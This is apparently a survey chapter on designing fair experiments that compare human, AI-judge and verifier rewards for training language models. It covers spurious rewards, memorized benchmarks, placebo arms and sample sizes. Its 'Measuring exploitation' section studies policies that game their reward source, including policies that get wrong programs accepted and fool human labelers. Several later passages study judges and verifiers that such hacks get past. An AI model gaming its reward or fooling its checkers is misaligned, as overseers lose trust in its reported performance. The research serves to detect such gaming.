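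Some failures are harder to spot than the Llama policy's. In Wang's study, the 7B judge accepted an answer that correctly gives the numbers of pictures three people drew as 5, 8 and 28, but gives the total as 31 instead of 41. A person skimming for strange text would probably accept it too, so readers need to check the facts and arithmetic in the outputs as well as look for signs of manipulation.

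## Reference answers, memorized benchmarks and missing baselines in verifier experiments

Wang's verifier had access to the correct answers and the AI judges didn't. That difference alone could explain the verifier's lead of roughly 2 points at the best checkpoints.

### Giving every scorer the answer key

The remedy is to vary access to the key separately from the scorer. For the pens question the key is "$12", and an experimenter can include it in the judge's prompt and on the labelers' screens or leave it out. That gives four arms, and each answers a different question:

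| Scorer | Without the reference answer | With the reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI judge | How well does a judge train a policy when nobody has worked out the answers? | Does a judge do better or worse than a program with the same key? |
| Human labelers | How well do people train a policy by reading solutions unaided? | What do people add to a program's check, or lose, when both have the key? |

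The difference between the two cells in a row measures how much the reference answer helps that scorer. A verifier with a reference answer belongs in the right-hand column. Comparing it with the other arms in that column gives the source effect. Comparing it with arms in the left-hand column gives a package effect, which combines the effect of the source with that of having the reference answer.

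Suppose a verifier raises a policy's accuracy by 20 points, while an AI judge raises it by 17 without the reference answers and by 19 with them. Then 2 points of the verifier's 3-point lead over the judge without answers come from access to the answers, and 1 comes from scoring with a verifier instead of a judge. A developer who has reference answers can choose between the verifier and the judge that sees the answers. A developer who has none can't use this verifier, so the relevant figure is the judge's 17-point gain without answers.

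If the verifier checks only a final number, the judge's answer key shouldn't include a worked solution. For programming tasks, the judge and the labelers need the verifier's test results. Scorers with identical keys can still disagree. If a response reaches the correct answer of $12 through two errors that cancel out, the verifier gives it full marks, while a person who knows the answer may still mark it down.

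### Gains from random and incorrect rewards

Even a verifier with a perfect key can produce gains that have nothing to do with the key. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, with GRPO, the update rule that DeepSeek used for R1. They kept the training settings constant and changed the rule that gave each response a 1 or a 0:

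- **Correct answer.** The response matches the reference answer.
- **Majority vote.** The response matches the answer that the model gave most often in 64 attempts before training, whether or not that answer is right.
- **Incorrect answer.** The response matches a majority answer known to be wrong. This arm used only the questions where the majority was wrong, so its prompts differed too.
- **Format.** The response puts something, right or wrong, in the box meant for the final answer.
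- **Random.** A coin flip decides.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) later tried similar rewards on a general-purpose Qwen model and a Meta Llama model in *Mirage or Method?*, using a variant of the same algorithm. The table gives changes in percentage points on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 competition-style problems. The first results column comes from Shao and colleagues, and the other two come from Wu, Wang and colleagues.

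| Reward | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score before training | 49.4 | 40.8 | 32.5 |
| Correct answer | +29.1 | +30.2 | +6.1 |
| Majority vote | +27.1 | +28.6 | +5.2 |
| Incorrect answer | +24.1 | +16.2 | −6.1 |
| Random | +21.4 | +16.7 | −5.7 |
| Format | +13.8 | +14.5 | −1.0 |

Rewarding the mathematics model at random produced almost three-quarters of the gain that rewarding correct answers did. On all three models, the majority-vote reward came within 2 points of the reward based on the answer key, although the program that computes it has no outside information about the answers.

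Shao and colleagues tested eight more models themselves. OLMo2 models, from the Allen Institute for AI, improved substantially only with correct answers, and Llama models mostly stayed flat or declined under the uninformative rewards. General-purpose Qwen2.5 models gained clearly from every reward except the random one, so the +16.7 for Qwen2.5-7B in the table probably depends on training settings that differed between the two studies.

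Random rewards can raise Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by about 20 points, so a new AI judge that produces the same gain has done no better than random rewards. This is a serious problem for comparisons of reward sources, because much of the open research on verifiers uses Qwen models. When Shao and colleagues reran two published methods that train with very little supervision, both worked on Qwen models but often failed to improve models from other families.

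### How a coin flip can change a policy

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so random rewards raise each response's probability as often as they lower it. Most of the penalized responses were correct, as were most of the rewarded ones, so the correctness of the rewarded responses isn't enough to explain any improvement.

Shao and colleagues traced the gain from random rewards to clipping, a safeguard that stops an update from moving a word's probability further once it has changed by 20% from its old value. The upper limit for a word with a probability of 0.85 is 1.02, which no probability can reach, while the limit for a word with a probability of 0.02 is 0.024. Random rewards can therefore keep raising the probability of likely words but soon stop raising that of unlikely ones, and over many updates the policy does more of what it already tended to do. When they removed clipping,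 random rewards no longer gave a reliable gain, though some runs still improved by chance.

What Qwen2.5-Math-7B already tended to do was write Python. Before training, 65% of its MATH-500 answers contained code, which it couldn't run, and it simply wrote down what it expected the output to be. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time and answers without it 28.0%. Random rewards eventually raised the share with code to 95.6%. If both accuracies had stayed the same, that shift alone would have raised the score to

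$$0.956 \times 60.9 + 0.044 \times 28.0 \approx 59.5,$$

a gain of about 10 points, or nearly half of the 21.4.

Other tests support this account but suggest it is incomplete. Forcing Qwen2.5-Math-7B to begin every answer with a sentence saying it would use Python raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training. The same sentence lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%. When the researchers withheld reward from answers containing code, the format reward stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The incorrect-answer reward still produced its full gain on MATH-500, so it must also have encouraged something else, such as less repetition.

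### Memorized answers or existing skill

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proposed the simpler explanation that Qwen models had been trained on the test problems. They gave models the first 60% of each problem and checked whether the models could complete it.

| Test set | Model | Rest of the problem reproduced exactly | Correct answer to the unfinished problem |
|---|---|---|---|
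| MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.6% | 53.6% |
| MATH-500 | Llama-3.1-8B | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0% | 1.0% |

If a model can answer a question when given only the first part of it, the question was very likely in its pretraining data. Such memorization would explain why random rewards help, because clipping favors words that are already likely, including those in memorized answers.

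Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on randomly generated arithmetic expressions with 5 or 10 steps, which no model could have memorized. With accurate rewards, the model improved steadily and surpassed the best of 16 attempts it made before this training. Random rewards produced unstable gains that were marginal at most, and rewards for wrong answers ruined the model's performance.

This result shows that random rewards don't improve performance on every task, but it doesn't isolate the effect of memorization. The new task differs from MATH-500 in type as well as novelty, and the model's existing habits may help less with long calculations. The accurate reward also changed, because the exact answers are long decimals that the model rarely produces, so the researchers gave partial credit for close answers. A fairer test would use new competition problems of the same type and difficulty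 as MATH-500.

*Mirage or Method?* disputes the memorization account, arguing that random rewards work when the model is already good at the task, whether or not it has seen the test. It measures how good the model already is by pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. Its main evidence comes from KOR-Bench, a set of reasoning puzzles with made-up rules. Neither Qwen2.5-7B nor Llama-3.1-8B could complete a single truncated question from the benchmark's Operation category, which asks for calculations with newly defined symbols, yet both had high pass@k there.

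| Operation questions | Before training | Correct answer | Random | Incorrect answer | Format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.2 | +55.2 | +26.4 | +33.6 | +10.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 60.4 | +15.6 | +8.8 | +9.6 | +8.4 |

Random rewards helped on a task with no sign of memorization and also helped a Llama model. On tasks where both models were weak, such as the benchmark's Puzzle and Cipher categories, the uninformative rewards had little effect or did some harm, while rewarding correct answers still helped.

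The evidence for prior fit also has gaps. Llama gained about the same from random, incorrect and format rewards, which suggests it learned something as simple as presenting its answer properly. Random rewards added 8.7 points to Qwen2.5-7B's starting score of 1.5% on SynLogic, a set of logic puzzles, although the theory predicts no meaningful gain. The truncation test can also miss memorized material, because a model's training data may contain similar questions in different words.

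Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for memorization inside the network. They tracked perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text, as Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on incorrect rewards. On MATH-500, perplexity fell for the correct answers but rose for the full text of problem and answer. With Llama and OLMo, it rose for both. They then copied internal activations from the trained model into the original one, layer by layer, to see which layers restored the correct answers gained in training. They concluded that layers 18 to 20 trigger the recall of a stored answer and that later layers adapt to it. Amplifying or suppressing particular neurons there raised or lowered the model's performance on contaminated questions.

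These experiments give stronger evidence of where the change happens than that it is memorization. Yan and colleagues ran the internal tests on questions that the model got wrong before training and right afterward, which they treated as leaked. But the model may always have been able to solve some of those questions with a better method. Accuracy also rose slightly on LiveMathBench, their uncontaminated control, and the same questions improved under correct, incorrect and random rewards. They attribute this to better formatting and abilities the model already had, which is close to the explanation in *Mirage or Method?*.

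The role of clipping is also in dispute. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, report gains from random rewards in Llama and in QwQ, a reasoning model, as well as in Qwen-Math, so memorization in one model family can't explain all the gains. They bound the effect of clipping and conclude that it is too small for the policy to learn from directly. In their account, clipping makes the policy more deterministic, which doesn't guarantee better answers. They also cite Oertell and colleagues, who found that random rewards didn't consistently help and sometimes hurt, and who attribute the reported gains to quirks of the algorithms and evaluations.

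Shao and colleagues left the mechanism to future work in the summary of their paper's first version. In the summary of the February 2026 revision, they name clipping as the explanation and add that the gains from random rewards "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". Their disagreement with Chen and colleagues over clipping therefore remains open.

Memorization and prior skill probably both contribute to Qwen's MATH-500 results. The choice of control depends on which contributes more. Testing on new problems rules out gains from memorized answers, but not gains from better formatting or more frequent use of a good method, which any reward might produce. Controlling for those gains requires a baseline trained on an uninformative reward.

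Memorized tests also tend to make reward sources look more alike. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition whose questions were public before Qwen2.5 was released, Shao and colleagues measured gains of 15.3 points from rewarding correct answers and 10.2 from random rewards. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than any of their models' training data, rewarding correct answers had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. A weak judge could therefore look nearly as good as a verifier on the older test.

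### A 15-point gain that vanished

Some gains attributed to verifiers disappear when researchers test the original model in the same way as the trained one. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, retested published models using the same verifier, prompt family and number of attempts for each. They averaged 32 attempts per question.

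Open-RS3-1.5B is a small model trained from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with verifier-based rewards. Its developers reported a score of 46.70% on AIME 2024, which corresponds to 14 correct answers out of 30.

| AIME 2024 | Score |
|---|---|
| Open-RS3, as its developers reported | 46.70 |
| Open-RS3, standardized test | 30.94 |
| Its starting model, standardized test | 31.15 |

Comparing Open-RS3's reported score with the starting model's standardized score implies a gain of 15.6 points. When both models are tested the same way, Open-RS3 scores 0.2 points lower than its starting model. Its average over six mathematics benchmarks is also slightly lower, at 49.0 compared with 49.5.

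Verifier training can still work. DeepScaleR-1.5B, which began from the same model, scored 38.5% on the standardized test, below its reported 43.1% but 7.4 points above the starting model. It also beat the starting model by 6.5 points on AIME 2025. Tu and colleagues accept that verifier training is effective but object to how researchers measure it. They also caution that some original reports used different metrics, so a gap between reported and standardized scores isn't necessarily an error by the developers.

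Giving one model more attempts than another can by itself create a large gap in their scores. Suppose a model solves a question 30% of the time. If it gets four independent attempts and one success is enough, its chance of passing is $1 - 0.7^4$, or 76%. Scoring the trained policy on four attempts and the starting model on one would therefore show a 46-point gain even if training had no effect. On AIME, changing only the random seed and the sampling settings can move a score by 3 to 5 points.

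The starting model also needs a good prompt. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's official chat template sharply lowered the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score, so much of its apparent gain from training only restored what it could already do without the template. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up from Shao and colleagues' team, describes a meaningless prompt that raised the same model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt, almost as much as training with random rewards did. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that training meant to improve reasoning should at least beat few-shot prompting, which only requires adding some worked examples to the prompt.

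Counting only correct answers can also distort a comparison. A verifier usually gives "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing can't lower a policy's reward, while a human labeler may prefer an honest admission to a confident error. On a set of factual questions, Tu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct left 1,136 unanswered, while a reasoning model of the same size trained with reinforcement learning left 103. On the questions that both attempted, the reasoning model's accuracy was 10.0%, compared with 12.5% for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. A model trained only to imitate reasoning examples left 102 unanswered, so verifier rewards weren't necessary for the change. But a benchmark that doesn't penalize wrong answers would still favor whichever arm guesses more, and reporting the number of unanswered questions makes that visible.

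### Subtracting a placebo

A placebo reward shows how much of a gain would have happened anyway. Let $G(s)$ be the gain from training on source $s$, $P$ the gain that training produces even with an uninformative reward, and $I(s)$ the part due to the information in the reward. If the parts simply add up,

$$G(s) = P + I(s),$$

then a random-reward arm measures $P$, and subtracting it from the other arms leaves $I(s)$. Suppose the earlier example had included such an arm, and it gained 15 points:

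| Arm | Gain | Gain minus placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier | 20 | 5 |
| Judge with the reference answer | 19 | 4 |
| Judge without it | 17 | 2 |
| Random reward | 15 | 0 |

Only 5 of the verifier's points and 2 of the unaided judge's are attributable to information, so the judge delivers 40% of the verifier's benefit from information. Without the placebo, the judge would appear to deliver 85% of the verifier's benefit. Giving the judge the reference answer doubles the value of its reward, from 2 points to 4. The verifier's 3-point lead over the unaided judge is the same with or without the placebo, because $P$ cancels.

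The subtraction assumes that $P$ is equal in every arm and doesn't interact with the information, which is doubtful. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, random rewards made Qwen2.5-Math-7B write more and more code. Correct-answer rewards also increased the share of code at first, but it later fell as the model got better at solving problems in words. The two arms weren't gaining the same 21.4 points from behaviors the model already had, so the remaining 7.7 isn't a precise measure of the answer key's contribution. If an informative reward replaces some of the placebo's gain instead of adding to it, subtraction understates the value of the information.

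Subtracting the placebo result can also overstate the answer key's effect. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 6.1 points on MATH-500 from correct answers and lost 5.7 from random ones. Subtracting the random-answer placebo gives an effect of 11.8 points, nearly twice the actual gain. That figure is right only if training on correct answers also caused a 5.7-point loss, which the correct answers then offset. It is safer to report both the gain over the starting model and the gain over the placebo.

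Small differences between arms also need precise measurement. With 500 test problems and accuracy near 70%, each arm's score has a standard error of about 2 points, and the difference between two arms has a standard error of about 2.9 points if their errors are independent. The judge's 2-point advantage over the random reward would therefore be indistinguishable from zero. The placebo arm also needs several seeds and as much training as the other arms. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B began to benefit from random rewards only after 100 steps, so a placebo run stopped at step 50 would have appeared to have no effect.

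### Choosing placebos, models and tests

The best placebo reward removes only the information about which responses are correct. A coin flip rewards about half the responses, while a verifier may reward one in ten. Shuffling the verifier's scores among the responses to each question avoids this difference, because each question then has as many rewarded responses as in the verifier arm.

A format-only reward measures only how much of the gain comes from putting the answer where the checker can find it. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this could account for up to 13.8 points of the 29.1-point gain, although rewarding the format also encouraged the model to write code.

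Random labels can serve as a placebo for arms trained on preference pairs. With DPO, a random label is on average the same as a tie, so random labels should do little beyond adding noise. If training also includes imitating the preferred responses, the placebo arm will show the gain from that step. A random-label arm would have helped in Tao and Li's study, where labels that always contradicted the crowdworkers still produced more than two-thirds of the full gain.

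The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends uninformative rewards as a routine check, together with tests on several model families. Results for each family should appear separately, because an average of Qwen's +21.4 and Llama's −5.7 from random rewards would describe neither family. Yan and colleagues found the same signs of memorization in Qwen3-8B as in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so a newer model from the same developer isn't an independent check.

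Tests released after the starting model rule out direct memorization, but they are often small. AIME has only 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 points, and more attempts per question don't make up for having so few. It helps to pool several new tests or to generate new problems by program, provided the generated problems resemble the task of interest. Researchers can keep older benchmarks in the results if they run the truncation test on them and label the ones the model can complete. Tu and colleagues suggest treating those as measures of memorization. When they showed Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 80% of each problem, it answered 58% of MATH-500 correctly and none of AIME 2025.

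## What a clean comparison requires

A research team first has to choose whether to measure the source effect or the package effect, because the arms must share different things in each case. Measuring the source effect requires arms that differ only in the reward source. Measuring the package effect requires arms with the same budget, starting model and final test, but each arm uses the prompts, number of labels and scoring method that are usual for its source.

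### Are low cost and high ability confounds?

AI judges are cheap, and the best ones have more knowledge than most crowdworkers. One could object that removing both advantages from a comparison also removes the reasons to use AI feedback. Banerjee and colleagues make the cost part of this argument. They criticize Lee and colleagues for collecting equal numbers of labels from people and the judge, which ignores how many more labels the judge could have supplied for the same money.

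The objection is correct for a package comparison, but many claims about reward sources go beyond one budget. In the earlier $10,000 example, the judge's package effect was +6 points because its labels cost $0.05 each. At $1 each, the same money would buy 10,000 judge labels and the effect would be −5 points, although the judge's verdicts would be the same. A claim that judges give better feedback than people can't depend on label prices or on which people the team hired, so ability confounds a source comparison in the same way as price. In any comparison with people, live scoring is part of the package, because people can't score outputs fast enough to do it.

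A team can estimate both effects by moving from the human setup to the AI-judge setup in steps and training a policy at each step. It first replaces the people with a judge of equal accuracy, then uses a stronger judge, then adds more labels, then switches to live scoring. The differences in results between successive steps add up to the package effect. The size of each difference may depend on the order of the steps, since extra labels could help more when they come from a stronger judge, so the team should choose the order in advance.

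### One protocol, step by step

The protocol needs tasks that all three sources can score. Mathematics would work, but programming has the advantage that experimenters can check a program against a small set of tests during training and a much larger hidden set afterward. The numbers below are illustrative.

1. Before training, the team writes down its main comparisons, the smallest difference that would matter, the length of training and the rule for choosing a checkpoint. It also freezes the judge's model, prompt and rating scale. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* found that switching the model alone could shift a judge's leniency by up to 56.1 percentage points. Banerjee and colleagues used only open-weight models, partly so that no developer could update one in the middle of the study.
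2. The team gathers programming problems newer than the starting model and divides them into training, validation and test sets. The training problems have a small test suite. The validation and test problems have a large one that no reward source sees.
3. One SFT model writes two programs for each of 5,000 training problems. Every source labels all 10,000 programs, including those it finds hard.
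4. Each label is a pass or a fail. The verifier runs the small suite. One group of programmers sees only the problem and the program, and a second group also sees the suite's results. Both have the same time limit. The judge labels the programs under both conditions too.
5. For the placebo arm, the team shuffles the verifier's labels between the two programs for each problem. This arm needs the same prompts and starting model as the others. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), two starting models changed by different amounts even when they trained on identical outputs with identical random rewards.
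6. Each set of labels trains a reward model with the same architecture and initial weights. Each reward model then trains a copy of the same policy, with the same algorithm, number of tuning trials and random seeds.
7. The large suites pick the checkpoint on the validation problems and score it on the test problems. Programmers who labeled nothing for any arm also compare a sample of the finished policies' programs, without knowing which arm wrote them.

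The common label form in step 4 matters because the form of a reward can affect performance even when its source stays the same. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) compared two rewards based on the same verifier, with the same environment, settings and number of training steps. One reward gave partial credit for each requirement that a program provably met, and the other gave only a pass or a fail. On code generation, the policy trained with partial credit scored 93.5%, and the one trained with pass or fail scored 71.0%. If an experiment gave one source partial credit and another only pass or fail, researchers could mistake a difference of that size for a source effect.

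The final tests need to be much more thorough than the verifier's. *Checking the Checkers* cites a study in which 80 times as many tests for HumanEval, a set of Python problems, lowered models' pass rates by up to 19.3–28.9%. Larger suites can also reject correct programs. In another study the survey covers, only about half of the programs that passed the original tests and failed the extended ones were wrong, so someone has to read a sample of the disagreements. The blind reviewers in step 7 are also needed because hidden tests measure the same kind of quality as the verifier and may favor its arm.

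The experiment also needs a sensitivity check. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a null test, which compares two samples from one model and should find no difference. The method it builds on also had positive controls, which are conditions already known to make a difference. Here, the positive control can be an arm trained on the verifier's labels with 20% flipped at random. By the earlier formula, those labels carry 36% of the information in the originals. If the flipped arm does as well as the unflipped one, the experiment can't detect a loss of nearly two-thirds of the information, and a tie between people and the judge would be weak evidence that they are equally good reward sources.

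The full design has 11 arms:

| Labels from | Sees the small suite's results | Trains a reward model | Scores live |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | No | Yes | No |
| People | Yes | Yes | No |
| Judge | No | Yes | Yes |
| Judge | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Verifier | Always | Yes | Yes |
| Placebo | – | Yes | Yes |
| Positive control | – | Yes | No |

### A verifier that scores directly

Because verifiers normally score programs while the policy trains and people don't, the design has two verifier arms. In one, the verifier labels the same 10,000 programs as the humans and the AI judge, and a reward model learns from those labels. In the other, the verifier scores the policy's programs during training.

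Suppose the policy trained on labels from people who saw the test results passes 54% of the hidden suites. The policy trained with the verifier passes 57% when the verifier's labels go through a reward model and 64% when the verifier scores live. The usual comparison would show a 10-point lead for the verifier, but only 3 of those points come from replacing people's verdicts with the verifier's. The other 7 come from live scoring. If the AI judge's policy also improves by about 7 points when the judge scores live, the gain from live scoring probably has little to do with verifiers in particular.

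A reward model trained on a verifier's labels will make mistakes on new programs that the verifier would not have made. The human arm has the same problem, so removing it from only one arm would bring back the confound. A team that can run only one verifier arm should use the reward model for a source comparison and live scoring for a package comparison.

### Measuring exploitation

A policy may be exploiting its reward source if its training reward rises faster than its score on the hidden tests. Let $O$ be the share of a policy's outputs that pass the hidden tests. Let $f^+$ be the share of failing outputs that the source accepts, and $f^-$ the share of passing outputs that it rejects. If the source accepts a share $T$ of all outputs, the gap is

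$$T - O = (1-O)\,f^+ - O\,f^-.$$

The gap can change for reasons other than exploitation, as a made-up training run shows:

| Stage | Pass hidden tests | Wrongly accepted, of failing outputs | Wrongly rejected, of passing outputs | Accepted by the source | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 20% | 10% | 48% | 8 |
| Middle | 60% | 20% | 10% | 62% | 2 |
| End | 60% | 50% | 10% | 74% | 14 |

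Between the start and the middle, the gap shrinks by 6 points because the policy writes fewer failing programs for the source to accept, although the source is no more accurate. Between the middle and the end, the policy gets much better at getting wrong programs accepted without getting better at programming. The two error rates distinguish these cases, and *Checking the Checkers* recommends reporting both on the policy's own outputs, at the start and end of training. Rates measured before training can be badly out of date. In one study that the survey cites, a verifier without reference answers caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one.

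In arms with a reward model, the original labelers need to judge some of the later outputs to distinguish two kinds of failure. If the reward model gives high scores to programs that the labelers reject, the policy has exploited the reward model, and fresh labels may help. If the labelers also accept programs that fail the hidden tests, the policy has learned to fool people, and more labels of the same kind would make little difference.

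All the sources should label one pool of saved outputs, with equal numbers from every arm. Otherwise the judge's error rate would be measured on programs from a policy that had learned to get past the judge, and people's error rate on different programs. *PROBE* (2026) shows that a second check on the same outputs can expose a judge's errors. It trained an auditor model to provoke AI agents into breaking rules, such as the rule against changing a record without the user's confirmation. An AI judge supplied part of the reward. Over training, the judge's count of violations of that rule rose from 133 to 302, but a program that looked for the missing confirmations found that none of the violations were real.

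The team can also build a known blind spot into the verifier. In one *Verifier Errors in RLVR* experiment, the verifier checked only the last part of each answer, so correct answers and hacks earned the same reward. A separate program checked the whole answer, which let the researchers measure exactly how much of the gain in reward came from correct answers.

A policy can exploit its reward source in some training runs and not in others. When Zhou trained a Gemma policy on its own verdicts with five seeds, the judge's pass rate rose significantly in three, by 16 to 21 points, while accuracy showed no significant change. A study with one seed could easily have missed this. An average over all five would have understated it in the runs where it occurred, so each run needs its own curve.

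### How many comparisons

Suppose the blind reviewers compare programs from two policies and choose the one they would rather maintain. If the win rate is near 50%, a 95% interval of plus or minus 3 points takes

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{0.03^2} \approx 1{,}070$$

independent comparisons. That is enough to describe the result with reasonable precision, but it isn't enough to detect a 3-point advantage reliably. If the true win rate were 53%, a study of this size would find a significant difference only about half the time. Raising that chance to 80%, the conventional level of statistical power, takes about 2,180 comparisons.

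If reviewers compare each policy with a fixed baseline instead of with the other policy, the difference between their win rates includes sampling error from both. Detecting a 3-point difference then takes about 4,360 comparisons per policy, or fewer if the policies tend to win and lose on the same prompts.

The comparisons also have to be independent. Ten comparisons on each of 107 problems give less information than one comparison on each of 1,070 problems, because a policy that wins once on a problem will probably win on it again. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that accounting for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test, to what one would expect from a ninth as many independent questions.

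For pass rates on the hidden tests, the team should compare the policies problem by problem. If $v$ is the variance of the difference between their scores on a single problem, detecting a difference $\delta$ with 80% power takes about

$$n = \frac{7.85\,v}{\delta^2}$$

problems. When the policies get different results on 20% of problems, $v$ is about 0.2, and detecting 3 points takes about 1,740 problems. Miller's example has a smaller variance, of 1/9, and needs 969.

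Having each policy attempt every problem several times reduces the number further. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calculates that the smallest significant difference on HumanEval's 164 problems is about 11 points with one attempt per problem and no pairing, and 2 to 4 points with paired results averaged over many attempts.

An AI judge that measures a secondary outcome, such as readability, may systematically overrate one policy. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) shows that having the judge score more questions doesn't reduce this error; only adding judges does. In Anand's data, asking judges to choose between two responses nearly removed the error. But a system won 8.6 points more often when its response came first, so judges need to see every pair in both orders. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing,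 2026) found that standard errors that ignored the choice of judge and prompt were 53–70% too small in two applications.

### When no difference appears

Suppose one policy wins 51% of 1,070 comparisons. The 95% confidence interval runs from 48% to 54%, so the difference isn't significant. But this doesn't show that the two reward sources are equivalent, because the result is compatible both with equal policies and with a 54% win rate, which a developer would care about.

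To show equivalence, the team has to name a margin before training, such as 47% to 53%. It can claim equivalence if the whole 90% interval falls inside that margin. The level is 90% because the method uses two one-sided tests, each with a 5% error rate. If the policies really are equal, about 2,380 comparisons give an 80% chance of showing equivalence. Halving the margin to ±1.5 points, the figure Zhang used in the study of leaky tests, raises the number to about 9,500.

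### Prompts and training runs

All these sample sizes apply to two particular policies. If the team trained both again with new seeds, it would get different policies and possibly a different winner. With $k$ training runs per arm and $n$ test problems, the variance of the measured difference is roughly

$$\frac{2\sigma^2}{k} + \frac{v}{n},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs of the same arm. More test problems shrink only the second term. If $\sigma$ is 2 points and each arm has one run, the difference has a standard error of at least 2.8 points, however large the test. Five runs per arm reduce that minimum to 1.3.

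Estimates of $\sigma$ vary widely. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the seed, and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The 7.7-point range was larger than any effect they had measured from changing the data or the recipe. The standard deviation was 4.4 points. They calculated that detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, with 90% power would take about 11 seeds per arm, and detecting one of 3.2 points would take about 40, both more than their budget allowed.

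*Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) found much less variation in reinforcement learning on code, with standard deviations of about 0.7 to 1.0 points for a 7B model and at most 0.5 for a 32B one. With a standard deviation of 1 point, about four seeds per arm would be enough to detect the 3.2-point effect. The Greek study may be a poor guide to reward training because it used SFT, as well as a different kind of model and a different test. Its estimate is also very uncertain because it comes from only three runs, which are compatible with a standard deviation anywhere from 2.3 to 27.7 points. Three seeds, the minimum that Tu and colleagues propose for verifier studies, may therefore be plenty or far too few, and finding out requires a pilot with several runs of one arm.

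Using the same seeds in every arm can help, because matching runs then see the data in the same order. *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* (2026) compared two training methods this way. The differences for its three seeds were 3.24, 3.70 and 2.50 points, with a mean of 3.15 and a 95% interval of 1.64 to 4.65. That interval accounts for variation between runs but treats the benchmarks as fixed. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) introduced a method that also accounts for variation in the test examples, by repeatedly resampling them together with the training seeds.

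With 11 arms, there are 55 pairs to compare. Even if no arm really differed from any other, an average of about three pairs would show a significant difference at the 5% level. The team should therefore name a few main comparisons in advance and correct the rest for multiple comparisons. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, applies such corrections and calculates how large a test must be to detect a given difference.

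### Checklist

| Item | Source comparison | Package comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and responses | Identical | Usual for each source |
| Labels | Same number and form | Same total cost, including setup |
| Ability and information | Matched, or varied separately | Usual for each source, and reported |
| Route to the policy | Same kind of reward model | Best available for each source |
| Starting model and tuning trials | Same | Same |
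| Control arms | Placebo and positive control | Placebo |
| Final test | Unseen by every source | Unseen by every source |
| Exploitation | Error rates on one shared pool of outputs | Error rates on one shared pool of outputs |
| Statistics | Several seeds, margin set in advance | Several seeds, margin set in advance |

Some of these requirements conflict. Restricting every source to pass-or-fail labels treats them alike but discards most of what people could say about a program. A judge weak enough to match the human labelers may be too weak for practical use. New test problems protect against memorization, but a team may struggle to find 2,000 of them. Collecting fresh labels during training would keep the reward models up to date, but by then the policies would be writing different programs, so the sources would no longer be labeling the same responses.

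The full design is also too expensive for most groups. With five seeds per arm, the 11 arms need 55 training runs. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) used 24 A100 GPUs for each run when it repeated the training of an 8B model. If each run took two days at $2 per GPU-hour, all 55 would cost about $127,000. The 20,000 human labels would add about $83,000 if programmers charged $50 an hour and spent five minutes on each program. These figures leave out tuning, the final reviews and the relabeling of saved outputs. At 40 seeds per arm, computing alone would cost about $1 million.

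A smaller group could keep four arms: people, a judge, a verifier and the placebo. The first three would all have the test results and supply rewards through reward models. With five seeds per arm and a 1.5B policy, this would take 20 much cheaper runs and half the human labels. Fewer arms would answer a narrower question, but with only one seed the group couldn't tell an effect of the reward source from ordinary variation between runs. Writing down the margin, reporting every seed and publishing the saved outputs cost almost nothing, and the published outputs would let another group add the human review that the first couldn't afford.

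## Published studies measured against the standard

Lee and colleagues' comparison, released in 2023 and published in 2024, is the closest published match to this protocol for the human and judge arms. It is also one of the oldest and uses Google models that are now long out of date, but it controls for more than most later studies do.

### The same pairs, labeled by people and by a judge

Lee and colleagues used three existing sets of human-labeled pairs, covering summaries of Reddit posts, helpful conversation and harmless conversation. The summarization set had 92,000 pairs and the other two had more than 40,000 each. They then had PaLM 2 Large label the same pairs. For each task, they trained one reward model on the human labels and another of the same size on the AI labels, then used each to train a copy of the same SFT policy with the same algorithm.

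People ranked the trained policies' responses, without ties. The training labels came from earlier OpenAI and Anthropic projects, so these people weren't grading a policy trained on their own choices, as AlpacaFarm's crowdworkers were.

| Outcome | AI labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: win rate over the SFT model | 71% | 73% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 59% | 61% |
| Helpful replies: win rate over the SFT model | 63% | 64% |
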